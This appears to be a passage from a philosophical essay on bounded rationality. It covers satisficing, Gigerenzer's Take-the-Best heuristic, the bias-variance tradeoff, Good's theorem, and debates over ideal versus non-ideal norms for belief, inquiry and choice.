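Simon thought that people often don't optimise, even in a way that accounts for the time and effort of deciding. They may instead *satisfice*, which means taking the first option that reaches a level they have set in advance. A buyer who will accept any three-bedroom house under £300,000 can stop at the first one she finds, without estimating what another week of searching would be worth.

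How well such a rule works depends on where someone uses it. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study this fit between a rule and its environment, which they call ecological rationality. One of their rules, Take-the-Best, can help someone guess which of two cities is larger. She starts with a list of cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, ordered by how reliably each picks out the larger city. She goes down the list until she reaches a cue that only one city has, chooses that city, and ignores the remaining cues. If no cue separates the cities, she tosses a coin.

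Linear regression is a fuller calculation that weights every cue and adds up the results. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested both methods on many data sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Take-the-Best predicted new cases better than regression did, particularly when there were few examples to learn from, and it used fewer than three cues on average.

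Ignoring information can help because prediction errors have two sources. A method may be wrong on average (bias), or its predictions may vary too much with the examples it learned from (variance). The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, plus noise that no method can remove. For example, a simple rule might have a bias of 2 and a variance of 10/n after n examples, while a full calculation has no bias and a variance of 90/n.

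| Examples | Error of the simple rule | Error of the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 0.9 |

The simple rule does better with fewer than twenty examples and worse with more.

Take-the-Best also does well when each cue outweighs all the cues below it combined, because the cues it ignores then can't change the choice. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition, but weights of 4, 3 and 2 don't, because the second and third cues together outweigh the first.

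The early contests made the rule look somewhat better than it is. They left out standard machine-learning methods, which Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues later found did just as well. A person also has to learn which cues are most reliable before she can use the rule, and this learning is easy to overlook when counting how few cues she looks at.

The results are compatible with a principle that Good proved in 1967, which implies that an agent who uses information ideally can't expect free information to make her decision worse. Regression does badly with ten examples because it treats its estimate of each weight as if it were the true weight. An ideal Bayesian would remain unsure about the weights and, by her own probabilities, would expect no harm from seeing the extra cues. Take-the-Best's success against a fuller calculation is therefore no evidence that it can beat the ideal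 agent.

Judging a rule by its success requires defining success. Fewer than 3% of credit-card transactions are fraudulent, so a rule that classifies every transaction as legitimate is right more than 97% of the time but detects no fraud. To choose a better rule, a bank has to decide how many honest customers it will inconvenience for each fraud it stops.

Gigerenzer has argued that researchers should give up coherence as a standard. Coherence can conflict with success, as in the Bayesian sampler, which gives up some coherence for accuracy. But Gigerenzer's own Take-the-Best heuristic relies on a consistent ranking of cues. If football ranked above universities, universities above airports, and airports above football, no cue would be the first to check.

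### Norms that an ideal agent would never need

An ideal agent never forgets anything, so it doesn't need advice on what to remember. A person can keep only some things easy to recall, and these should be the ones she is most likely to need. *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (Hooker, 1994) distinguishes idealisations that simplify quantities and can be reversed from those that can't. A physicist who ignores air resistance can add it back later. A theorist who assumes unlimited memory has removed the problem of what to forget, and won't solve it by adding a memory limit to the same theory.

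Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argued that to have beliefs and desires at all, a creature needs some ability to draw conclusions, but not a perfect one. If a man never drew any conclusion from "it is raining", we would doubt that he believed it, but he can believe it and still miss many of its consequences. Most people who reason badly are well above this minimum.

Aronowitz suggests that deciding between the structural and dispositional readings would require standards for efficiency, partial coherence and learning over time, but does not work them out. Efficiency might be judged by comparing how much accuracy two people get from the same number of samples. A standard of partial coherence might require the walker's beliefs about rain, wind and umbrellas to fit together without requiring them to fit everything else she believes. Her learning might be judged by whether her forecasts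 improve from year to year.

Efficiency seems unlikely to settle what to call the diner's preference, since she goes through the same steps on both readings. A norm for learning looks more promising because it has to specify what should change with experience. Suppose that under this norm, people's preferences should respond to how food tastes but not to how carefully they study the menu. On the dispositional reading, studying the menu carefully can change the diner's preference, because it changes which dish she tends to favour, whereas on the structural reading it only helps her see a ranking she already has. The norm therefore favours the structural reading, though a dispositional theorist could reject the norm.

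The philosopher David Thorstad develops norms for inquiry that are separate from norms for belief. Suppose a woman reads two reviews of kettles and buys one. Her opinion about which kettle is best may be badly supported, and may even conflict with her other beliefs. On Thorstad's view, her inquiry could still be rational, because that depends on whether, given the reasons she had, reading more would have been worth her while. If she had been choosing a surgeon, two reviews would have been too few.

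Morton asks whether norms for imperfect agents need to be rules. Few philosophers expect to find rules that tell people what to believe. Philosophers have principles for weighing evidence, less definite ones for gathering it, and even less definite ones for judging which hypotheses are worth considering. Morton suspects the same is true of decisions.

### Why keep the ideal

The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends ideal epistemology, the study of how an agent without human limitations should form beliefs. She agrees that nobody should blame people for missing a standard they can't reach, but we also use standards to evaluate people without blaming them. For example, most of us fall short of moral perfection without being called immoral, yet few would conclude that ethics should study only the ideals that ordinary people fully attain.

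Standards that make allowances for human limits also have to specify which limits count. Suppose a man loses money because he never learned to compare interest rates. If his ignorance counts as a limit, he may have done as well as he could. If only the limits of the brain he was born with count, he could have learned and didn't. Simon warned that part of what theorists call the environment may lie inside the organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one theory treats limits on memory as part of the environment, while another treats them as limits on behaviour. The ideal standard avoids these choices because it makes no allowances.

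This is a good reason to keep the ideal as a fixed point of comparison. But that comparison doesn't solve the problem of second best, because the walker can know exactly how far she is from the ideal without knowing which mistake to correct first.

### Which standards depend on where preferences are

To measure how far the diner's preferences are from the ideal, we have to know whether they are a hidden ranking, which would satisfy IIA, or her tendencies, which would not. A norm of partial coherence has the same problem. We can measure losses to a Dutch book without settling this, because both readings predict the same bets, but Konek's example shows that we may learn little from those losses about the quality of someone's decisions.

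We can apply bounded optimality without identifying the agent's preferences, because Russell and Subramanian's utility function defines the designer's problem. Icard's thin conception of rationality also does not require us to identify them, and neither does Gigerenzer's standard when a question has a correct answer, such as which of two cities is larger. Thorstad needs an account of which results of inquiry are valuable, and an efficiency norm needs a measure of good results, but neither the account nor the measure has to be based on the agent's own preferences.

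At dinner there is no such external answer, so someone has to supply the utility function. A friend ordering for the diner will choose aubergine from both menus if he goes by a hidden ranking that puts aubergine first, but noodles from the long menu if he goes by what she tends to choose. The best program for choosing her dinner also depends on whether the utility function is based on that ranking or on her tendencies.

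Resource rationality adds a complication because it subtracts the effort of choosing from the value of the meal. A diner might order the first dish she sees because she dislikes reading menus, in which case saving effort is one of her preferences. She might also place the same order because she finds it hard to concentrate, in which case the effort limits how well she can satisfy her preferences.
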